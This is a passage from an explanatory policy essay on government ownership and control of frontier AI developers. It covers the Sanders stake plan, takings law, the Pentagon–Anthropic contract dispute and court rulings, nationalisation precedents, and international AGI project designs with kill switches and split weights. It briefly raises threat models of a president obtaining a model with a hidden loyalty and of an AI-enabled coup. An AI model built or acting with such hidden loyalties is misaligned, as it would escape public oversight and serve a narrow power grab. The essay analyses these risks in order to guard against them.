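DeHaven warns that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Two former officials who ran the US chip subsidy programme raised the same worry about Intel, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

The conflict already exists to some extent, because the government taxes profits. The economist Dean Baker has compared the corporate tax to a partnership, as Avi-Yonah recounts. At the current rate of 21 per cent, the Treasury collects 21 cents of each extra dollar a company earns. If the government also owned half the stock, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, bringing its total to about 60 cents. A safety rule that cost AI companies $10 billion in profit would then cost the government about $6 billion instead of about $2 billion. Voters who received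 a yearly cheque might object to the rule too.

Evidence from other industries supports the worry. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke pollution and drinking-water laws more often and were less likely to be punished for it. Most belonged to local governments, which are hard to fine because taxpayers end up paying. The effect might therefore be weaker for a company that is half private.

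Separating the shareholder from the regulator should help. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but one ministry manages the shares and a separate agency inspects the platforms. Sanders's commission would similarly have no power to regulate and could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company. Avi-Yonah adds that voters may blame the government for any harm done by a company in which it owns shares. That would give officials a reason to be careful, but it might also tempt them to hide problems.

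### One owner of every rival

If the same fund owned half of every AI company, the companies might compete less hard. American Action Forum argues that the fund's directors would share the same goals and so tend to vote the same way. It overstates the law in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds legally own shares in most large competing companies. But US law limits when one person can sit on the boards of two competitors.

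The Cournot model gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose managers count a dollar of a rival's profit as worth λ dollars of their own company's. With n identical firms, the price then exceeds the unit cost by

(a − c) × (1 + λ(n − 1)) / (n + 1 + λ(n − 1)).

When λ is 0, this is the ordinary formula, and five firms charge a margin equal to 17 per cent of a − c. When λ is 1, they behave like a monopolist and the margin rises to 50 per cent. λ is 0.5 if a fund owns half of every firm, a different private investor owns the other half of each, and managers weigh their owners' interests by the size of their stakes. The margin is then 38 per cent, and the five firms price as if there were fewer than two.

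Real managers may not behave this way. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found in 2018 that airline tickets cost 3 to 7 per cent more on routes where the same investors owned the competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and concluded that common ownership was not the cause. The calculation also assumes that the fund wants profit, but Sanders's commission would have to promote fair competition. The risk would grow if Congress came to depend on the payout.

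Coordination among developers could benefit safety. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, but a shareholder with half the votes at every American developer could ask all of them to slow down together. The bill appears to rule this out, because it forbids the commission from voting in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" the competitive conduct of rivals. Voting at every developer to delay the next training run would probably have that effect. Congress could allow joint action on safety while still banning it on prices.

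### Tax or taking

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that this protection covers stock, even if the government calls the seizure a tax. Otherwise, he argues, the government could take half of someone's house and call that a tax too. Somin also rejects the claim that AI belongs to everyone because it builds on shared knowledge. He argues that almost every product does.

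Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. But a 2015 ruling weakens this precedent. The Court held that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers give up part of their crop, 47 per cent of it in one year. It said the oysters were different because they had originally belonged to the state.

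The bill's description of AI as a public resource may therefore matter legally, because it would put AI companies in a position closer to that of the oyster packers than that of the raisin growers. But the public's claim to the writing that trained a model does not obviously extend to the company's shares, which would also carry votes. The bill looks vulnerable under these precedents. A cash tax that companies could choose to pay in stock would be easier to defend, but fewer companies might hand over voting shares.

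### Moving abroad

A company might try to avoid the tax by reincorporating abroad. Under the bill, the United States would still treat it as American if its former shareholders kept more than half the stock, or if its managers stayed mainly in the country along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Groups with substantial business in the new home country would be exempt. These rules make it hard to avoid the tax by reincorporating, and a developer can't easily move its data centres.

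Researchers can move abroad more easily than companies can. The new shares would halve the value of the stock that employees already hold, which gives them a reason to leave for a company the tax doesn't cover. The rules cover a foreign company that acquires an American one, but not a company that former employees start in London or Toronto. It is uncertain how many would leave, because a new company abroad would still need chips, capital and permission to sell in the United States.

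### Who would control the commission

Somin also warns the bill's supporters not to create powers that they would not trust their opponents to use. If every company complied with the bill, four of the seven commissioners would control half the votes at every large American AI developer. At present, a president who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty would need help from someone inside an AI company, but one who controlled the commission could replace objecting directors at several companies at once.

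The commission bears only a limited resemblance to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz say it is modelled on the Federal Reserve and expect it to resist political pressure for that reason. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms. The commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so most would leave together and one president could nominate nearly all their successors. The commission would also sit inside the Treasury and have to consult the secretary of labor, whom the president can dismiss. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has been narrowing officials' protection against dismissal. In 2025 it let Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while their lawsuits continued, although it suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case.

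Longer, staggered terms and a list of nominees from the minority party would make the commission harder to capture. Congress could also limit the fund to non-voting shares. The fund could then pay the same dividend without giving anyone control of the companies, though the founders would keep their power.

Avi-Yonah prefers control, since regulation is the main benefit of a public stake, and proposes a golden share in each leading developer. The share need not pay anything, so its holder would not profit from lax rules. It could carry a veto over a short list of decisions, such as selling the company to a foreign buyer or moving model weights abroad. But a president who alone could approve a sale might ask for something unrelated in return, so the law should require a second body's agreement and let the company appeal to a court.

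## Government command and nationalisation

A golden share gives the state a veto through a company's charter. A government can also direct an AI company without owning any of it, through its powers as a customer, a border authority and a military commander. Investors then keep their profits and votes, but officials take some operational control.

The table lists the main tools of the US government, from the weakest in law to the strongest.

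| Tool | Legal basis | Main limit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | none needed | officials may not suppress speech by threats | none |
| Purchasing terms | procurement law | no punishing suppliers for their opinions | payment for work done |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | covers foreign access, not use at home | none |
| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | covers only patent applications | possible, for proven losses |
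| Compulsory order | Defense Production Act of 1950 | must serve national defence | the normal price |
| Temporary seizure | a specific act of Congress | few such acts remain | fair payment for use and losses |
| Nationalisation | a specific act of Congress | must serve a public purpose | full market value |

In practice, a request from officials who could ban a company from federal contracts may achieve more than a formal order backed by a small fine.

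### A request to stop research

On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks before the report, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

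VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause in their joint statement, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson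 (2026) interpreted this argument as resistance to restrictions on American laboratories. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any laboratory stopped work.

The main weakness of informal pressure is that the public cannot tell whether a company agreed to a request because it shared the agency's worry or because it feared what would happen if it refused. A written order would specify what it forbade, and a company could challenge it in court. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private parties suppress speech, but a company relying on that ruling would have to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs.

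VandeHei calls the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking". That seems fair in this case, because publishing a new method of attack could help criminals before banks had time to change their systems. But he also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and no statute gives it a general power to do so. If the report is right, developers have accepted a veto that outsiders cannot review.

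### The Pentagon's contract terms

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began as a commercial one, in which a buyer can normally insist on its terms and a seller can refuse them. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

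That autumn the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons unsupervised, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not see how the department used its model.

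A promise to obey the law protects the public only as well as the law does. For example, US agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of such records into individual profiles. The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the defense secretary can rewrite it.

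The department also had a serious argument. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on. Anthropic's executives are also unelected. If Congress had set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, neither the company nor the defense secretary would have needed to set them.

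On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would either use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate or label it a *supply-chain risk*, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

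At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

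Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows.

The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By the time of the ruling, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin replied that the department could choose another supplier but could not try to punish Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal publication, had warned months earlier that Hegseth's public statements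 might cause the government to lose the case.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the department under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which officials have rarely used. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, while Henderson had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

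Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable. If that is enough to justify an exclusion, a defense secretary can choose which developers to exclude and may choose the ones that argue. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and said the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

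The request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the appeals court has left in place Anthropic's exclusion from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them, though Lin's judgment set aside the wider ban.

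Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. A developer that sold mainly to the military would have had to give in or close. The refusal didn't deprive the military of AI, since Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A company's refusal can publicise a dispute and bring it before a judge, but it can't keep AI from the military unless competitors refuse too.

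### Export controls and secrecy orders

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed software, chips or technical knowledge abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign researcher inside the United States can also count as an export, so a strict rule could disrupt work within a laboratory. Commerce briefly used this power on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Companies have few ways to challenge such decisions in court and receive no compensation for lost sales. But the controls generally do not cover material that anyone can read or download, so they are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights.

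Secrecy orders are a narrow form of government control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency says that publication would harm national security. The inventor can seek compensation for damage caused by the order. In 1978 the NSA had such orders placed on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. After a public outcry, the government withdrew both within months.

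An AI developer can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Officials can't classify its discoveries either, because the ordinary rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. This may explain why the NSA would ask laboratories to stop their cryptography research instead of ordering them to. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which federal law has treated since 1946 as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

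### Compulsory orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. It lets a president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. Another part of the act lets the government collect information from industry, and in 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

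Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and rents 80,000 of them to an AI developer. The Defense Department places a priority order for 50,000. The cloud company can supply 20,000 spare chips but must take the other 30,000 from the developer, whose next training run will take about 1.6 times as long. The department pays the usual price. The developer gets no damages, because the Defense Production Act protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they had to displace. The government has decided which AI project comes first without changing who owns either company.

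Hegseth's threat against Anthropic was more ambitious. The government's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product. If the department only wanted the existing Claude without two contract clauses, the dispute would be over whether those clauses are regular terms. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do things Claude now refuses, the department would be asking for a product that didn't exist. Rozenshtein (2026) similarly thought, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, that the answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides.

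The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the threat as probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history, from an administration that had promised to cut regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the act so that officials could "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

The administration never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on it. Using the act would also have contradicted the designation the administration made instead. As Lin noted, it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

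### The steel mills

The leading case on seizure began with a labour dispute during the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman feared that a strike would stop weapons production, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills, as Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on behalf of the government.

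In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. A president's authority has to come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories to settle labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman gave the mills back, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

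Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI laboratory by decree would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

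Congress has left a few seizure powers in force. A 1948 law lets the president take over a plant, in return for fair payment, if its owner refuses to fill certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. The drafters had factories and mines in mind, so the government would have to persuade a court that a data centre is a plant and that access to a model is an article it produces.

Temporary seizure can be orderly when Congress supports it. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, and the government ran them until March 1920. Congress guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on the railways' earnings in the three years to June 1917. That formula would suit a frontier developer badly, because its past profits are a poor guide to what investors expect it to earn.

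### What nationalisation would cost

*Nationalisation* permanently transfers a company or its assets to the state. The Constitution requires just compensation, which normally means market value. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at its share sale, roughly a fifth of federal spending in 2025. Senator Sanders estimates that a half stake in the large AI companies would be worth $7 trillion, so buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion.

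A government could be tempted to lower a developer's price before buying it. If it banned federal contractors from using the developer's models and then bought the company a year later, the owners would have to show how much of the fall in value the ban had caused. A rule that the government must pay what the company was worth before any such measure would remove the temptation.

The buyer would also take on Anthropic's huge compute bills, but it would not own the researchers. They could demand a large raise to stay, like the manager of the coal mine in Hart's example.

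### How atomic energy passed into private hands

The United States has put a dangerous technology in public ownership before. The *Atomic Energy Act* of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all *fissile material*, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making that material or for atomic weapons. It entitled owners of existing material or patents to compensation, but there were few such owners because the government had paid for nearly all the work.

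| Act | Who could own fissile material | Who could own a power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | the state | the state |
| 1954 | the state, which leased it to users | companies with a licence |
| 1964 | the state or companies with a licence | companies with a licence |

The government owned the nuclear assets and set the goals, while contractors controlled much of the daily operations. Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Congress gave up public ownership of the fuel after 18 years but kept licensing and inspection, and weapons remained with the state throughout.

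The comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- The government built the bomb and later let companies in. Private investors paid for frontier AI, so a public monopoly would mean buying them out.
- An inspector can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. A thief can copy model weights without leaving a gap.
- Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent of the fissile type of uranium, and bombs about 90 per cent, so the law can treat them differently. The same AI model can write a payroll program and look for weaknesses in encryption.
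- Almost no business depended on atomic energy in 1946. A state monopoly on frontier AI would cut off or take over a service that many companies already use.

Advanced chips are a closer match for fissile material, because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could leave chips in private hands and license only the largest collections of them. But companies already own millions of these chips, and licensing the biggest data centres would not control a model that runs in a small one.

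### Whether the state should own frontier AI

Security is the most common argument for nationalisation. AI developers largely police their own security, and a state could guard model weights as it guards nuclear weapons. But a state can protect weights without owning the company. The Defense Department gave Anthropic clearance for top-secret work after an 18-month vetting process, while the company was still private. State ownership also doesn't guarantee security. Spies inside the US Army's wartime atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb by 1949. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and other governments used them in major attacks the next year.

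Supporters also argue that decisions about such a powerful technology should belong to people whom voters can remove. This is a strong argument against Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, where no shareholder can outvote him. It is weaker when a president decides in secret. Elections every four years are also slow compared with the pace of AI development.

A merger under public ownership could reduce racing between American companies. In the earlier calculation, a single developer was safer than four racing ones unless its chance of abusing its position exceeded about 13 per cent. The case for nationalisation therefore depends heavily on how likely the government is to abuse its power. A government would start with an advantage over any company because it already commands soldiers and police.

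Nationalisation would also put the executives and engineers who might refuse to help with an AI-enabled coup under the president's command. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could publish its reasons for refusing, sue the government and keep selling to other customers. The director of a government laboratory who refused the same demand could be dismissed immediately, and might break the law by publishing their reasons.

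A government that owns a technology may also hide its dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because of that conflict. The commission had also played down the danger that fallout from weapons tests posed to people downwind in Nevada and Utah. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a fund to compensate them.

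R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings. It argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that competition finds good ideas better than officials do. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Its argument about innovation is persuasive for ordinary products, but less so for a capability that the public might want developers to pursue slowly.

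If Congress nationalised a developer, it could reduce the danger by separating the laboratory from the armed forces. Commissioners with long, staggered terms could run the laboratory, a different agency could inspect it, and the law could protect staff who refused unlawful orders and reported them to Congress or a court. A president determined to gain control would attack these protections first, so they would have to be in place before the government took over.

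### A forecast from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He thought start-ups could not protect the technology from Chinese spies and could not be trusted to command it. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and the laboratories to join more or less voluntarily. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing, and did not expect literal nationalisation.

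By December 2026, part of this had happened. Security agencies were examining unreleased models, and Trump had put the director of national intelligence in charge of the administration's AI task force. But the leading developers were still separate, competing companies, and one had just sold shares to the public. The Pentagon had also expelled one of these developers over two clauses in a contract, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the government to draw the best laboratories closer.

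His deadline has not passed, and a theft of model weights or a war could still lead to such a project. But so far, officials have found cheaper ways to influence developers. If a government can delay a model with a private request and turn to another supplier when one refuses, it has less reason to spend $1.5 trillion on a company.

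## One shared project among companies or countries

Without seizing a company, a government can use laws to steer frontier AI development into a single body owned jointly by several companies or countries. Three proposals describe such a body in some detail: a listed company open to investors worldwide, a partnership between the United States and its allies, and an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

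### A company open to the world's investors

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on an existing institution, the stock market. In the fullest version of the plan, one American company leads the development of AGI, and people and governments anywhere can buy its shares. Rival powers such as China could invest too, with any one country perhaps allowed to own up to 20 per cent of the company.

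Voting rights would be more restricted than rights to profits. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests ordinary shares with one vote each, which anyone could buy, and shares with 10 or 1,000 votes each for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. With multiples this large, the 20 per cent limit would be a poor guide to control. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. A country that owned a fifth of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 per cent of the votes.

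The company would hold the model weights. Its host government could stop it from selling unsafe products or training more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise harder to break, the company could keep some data centres and weights abroad. Foreign governments could also share a kill switch. For example, nine countries could each send the American data centres a regular signed message, and the machines would run only while at least four messages arrived, so it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop them.

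In the single-company version, the government could subsidise the chosen company, keep advanced chips from its rivals and waive competition law so that the company could buy those rivals. The government could also require a licence for frontier development and issue only one. Bostrom describes another version with several companies and none of these measures, which is close to today's industry. He does not say which version is better.

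The argument for the plan is largely about self-interest. Powerful people who own shares would resist a seizure, and a rival country with a stake in the company's success would have less reason to race it or sabotage it. Bostrom also argues that the plan is fairer than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans, it would be 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would own none of it. But this comparison leaves out the share classes, which could distribute votes far more unequally than profits.

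Foreign investors would also depend on the host government's restraint. A government that can halt a company's training runs can demand concessions without taking anyone's shares. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the industry closer to Bostrom's plan for profits but did little to spread control, since the founders kept a majority of the general vote.

### A partnership led by Washington

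*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a public-private partnership in which the US government, its allies, technology companies and large investors share the cost. The partnership would be modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which member countries that pay more get more technology and earlier access.

Allies would probably have no votes. The paper considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by contributions, but predicts that the United States would reject them all because they could cause deadlock or leave it outvoted. US officials would consult the allies and then decide. The data centres would be in the United States, and its security agencies would guard them.

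Member countries could use the finished model through a central service. Alternatively, licensed companies in each country could receive the weights, adapt the model and sell access to it. The paper compares these companies to power stations that receive enriched uranium from a central plant. Inspectors would check that the companies did not pass on the weights or give the model dangerous abilities.

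The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train a pilot model. If the pilot went well, manufacturers would sell the partnership their newest chips first, or even exclusively for a time. Other companies could still legally train a frontier model but might be unable to get the chips for it. They could join the project, build smaller models or wait for older chips.

Allies could still restrain Washington by threatening to leave. They have leverage at the start, because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. But they would lose much of it once the Americans had the chips and the trained model. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the wartime atomic bomb project, and after the war the United States shut them out of decisions and denied them the bomb.

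The paper ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. Its argument that data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars would strain even the largest companies has weakened, because Anthropic alone has since made commitments on that scale.

### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, an international satellite project, gave America's allies votes. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three of its fifteen directors chosen by the president, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how, in 1964, the United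 States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. The US government kept the United Nations out of the talks, partly because it expected developing countries to want one vote per nation.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. Later members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, and every founder gave up votes in proportion. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent initially, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. (The first figure may be a slip for 61.0, since a 17 per cent cut would take 60.1 below half.)

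The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not take the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, so Europe could delay these but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

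American dominance of Intelsat was meant to be temporary. The Europeans accepted the interim terms in return for a promise to negotiate permanent ones later, when both sides expected the American technical lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Intelsat took over its own management from COMSAT by 1979, and each country got one vote in a new assembly. Members could also set up regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

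By then the United States had got much of what it wanted. It had chosen satellites that stay above a fixed point on the ground, which suited developing countries because the ground stations were cheaper. The network had reached every continent by 1969. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

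### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Leaving Taiwan out at first might make it easier for China to take part, and Taiwan could join later.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that followed the project's rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Companies' shares would carry no votes. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, what goals to train into the models, and when to release them, would need a two-thirds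 majority.

The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. One way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing, uses geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the key is the place where the line crosses an axis, any two people who each know one point can find it, while one person alone learns nothing about it. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders could find the key. The method protects weights in storage, but a model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States.

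As a further safeguard, every founder would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The United States might not accept this, so Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, suggests instead letting each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would receive some of its profits and access to its models, while those that didn't would lose all trade in AI. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, hoping to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses.

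| | Bostrom's single company | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | investors worldwide | members, on terms they negotiate | shareholders, with 10% for countries that follow the rules |
| Votes | depend on share class | none, as Washington decides | US 52%, but major decisions need two-thirds |
| Weights | the company | the project, perhaps also licensed companies | split among the founders |
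| Power to stop | host government, perhaps also a group of foreign ones | US government | each founder, through kill switches |
| Rivals | may lose chips or licences, or be bought | wait for chips or join | need permission for large training runs |

### What 52 per cent of the votes can do

Suppose one member of a shared project has 52 per cent of the votes and six others have 8 per cent each. If decisions need a simple majority, the large member always wins. If they need 60 per cent, it has to persuade at least one other member, but the other six have only 48 per cent between them, so they still can't pass anything without it.

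Raising the threshold protects the small members but slows decisions. To estimate these effects, suppose each small member has a 50% chance of supporting any proposal from the large member, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Small members it must persuade | Chance that its proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| more than 50% | none | 100% |
| 60% | 1 | 98% |
| two-thirds | 2 | 89% |
| 75% | 3 | 66% |
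| 90% | 5 | 11% |
| 100% | 6 | 2% |

The 60 per cent rule barely restrains the large member, because it could offer one ally extra chips in return for its vote. A 90 per cent rule protects the small members well, but the project would struggle to agree on anything, including an urgent repair to its security. The large member has a veto under all of these thresholds and would lose it only if it had a smaller share of the votes. If it had 40 per cent, the other six could reach 60 per cent without it. Intelsat's 1973 cap was also 40 per cent, although its voting thresholds were different.

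The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when a vote fails. If training continues until members vote to stop it, the large member can keep it going by vetoing that decision. If every training run needs approval, a deadlock prevents any new run. A project could therefore require two-thirds of the votes to start a run or release a model, but let members with 20 per cent halt either for a month. Some would misuse that power to win concessions, but a month's delay is easier to remedy than a dangerous release.

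The two-thirds rule in Forethought's proposal may not stop the United States from making major decisions alone. The eight smaller founders have 15 per cent of the votes, and blocking a major decision takes more than a third, so they would need help from countries that had bought shares. If companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought 22 of the 23 per cent on sale, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly the two-thirds it needs. The proposal's summary would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, so any four could block a decision, but the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

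### Whether the West should have only one project

Voting rules can make a shared project safer, but merging existing projects might still be a mistake. In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how a single Western project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

The case for a merger begins with the race against China. A project with all the West's compute might pull further ahead and so have time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China might merge its own developers too, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project down. A large project might also be bureaucratic and short of new ideas. And politicians who had presented the merger as a way to beat China would find a pause hard to justify. This last objection is serious, because a lead makes development safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.

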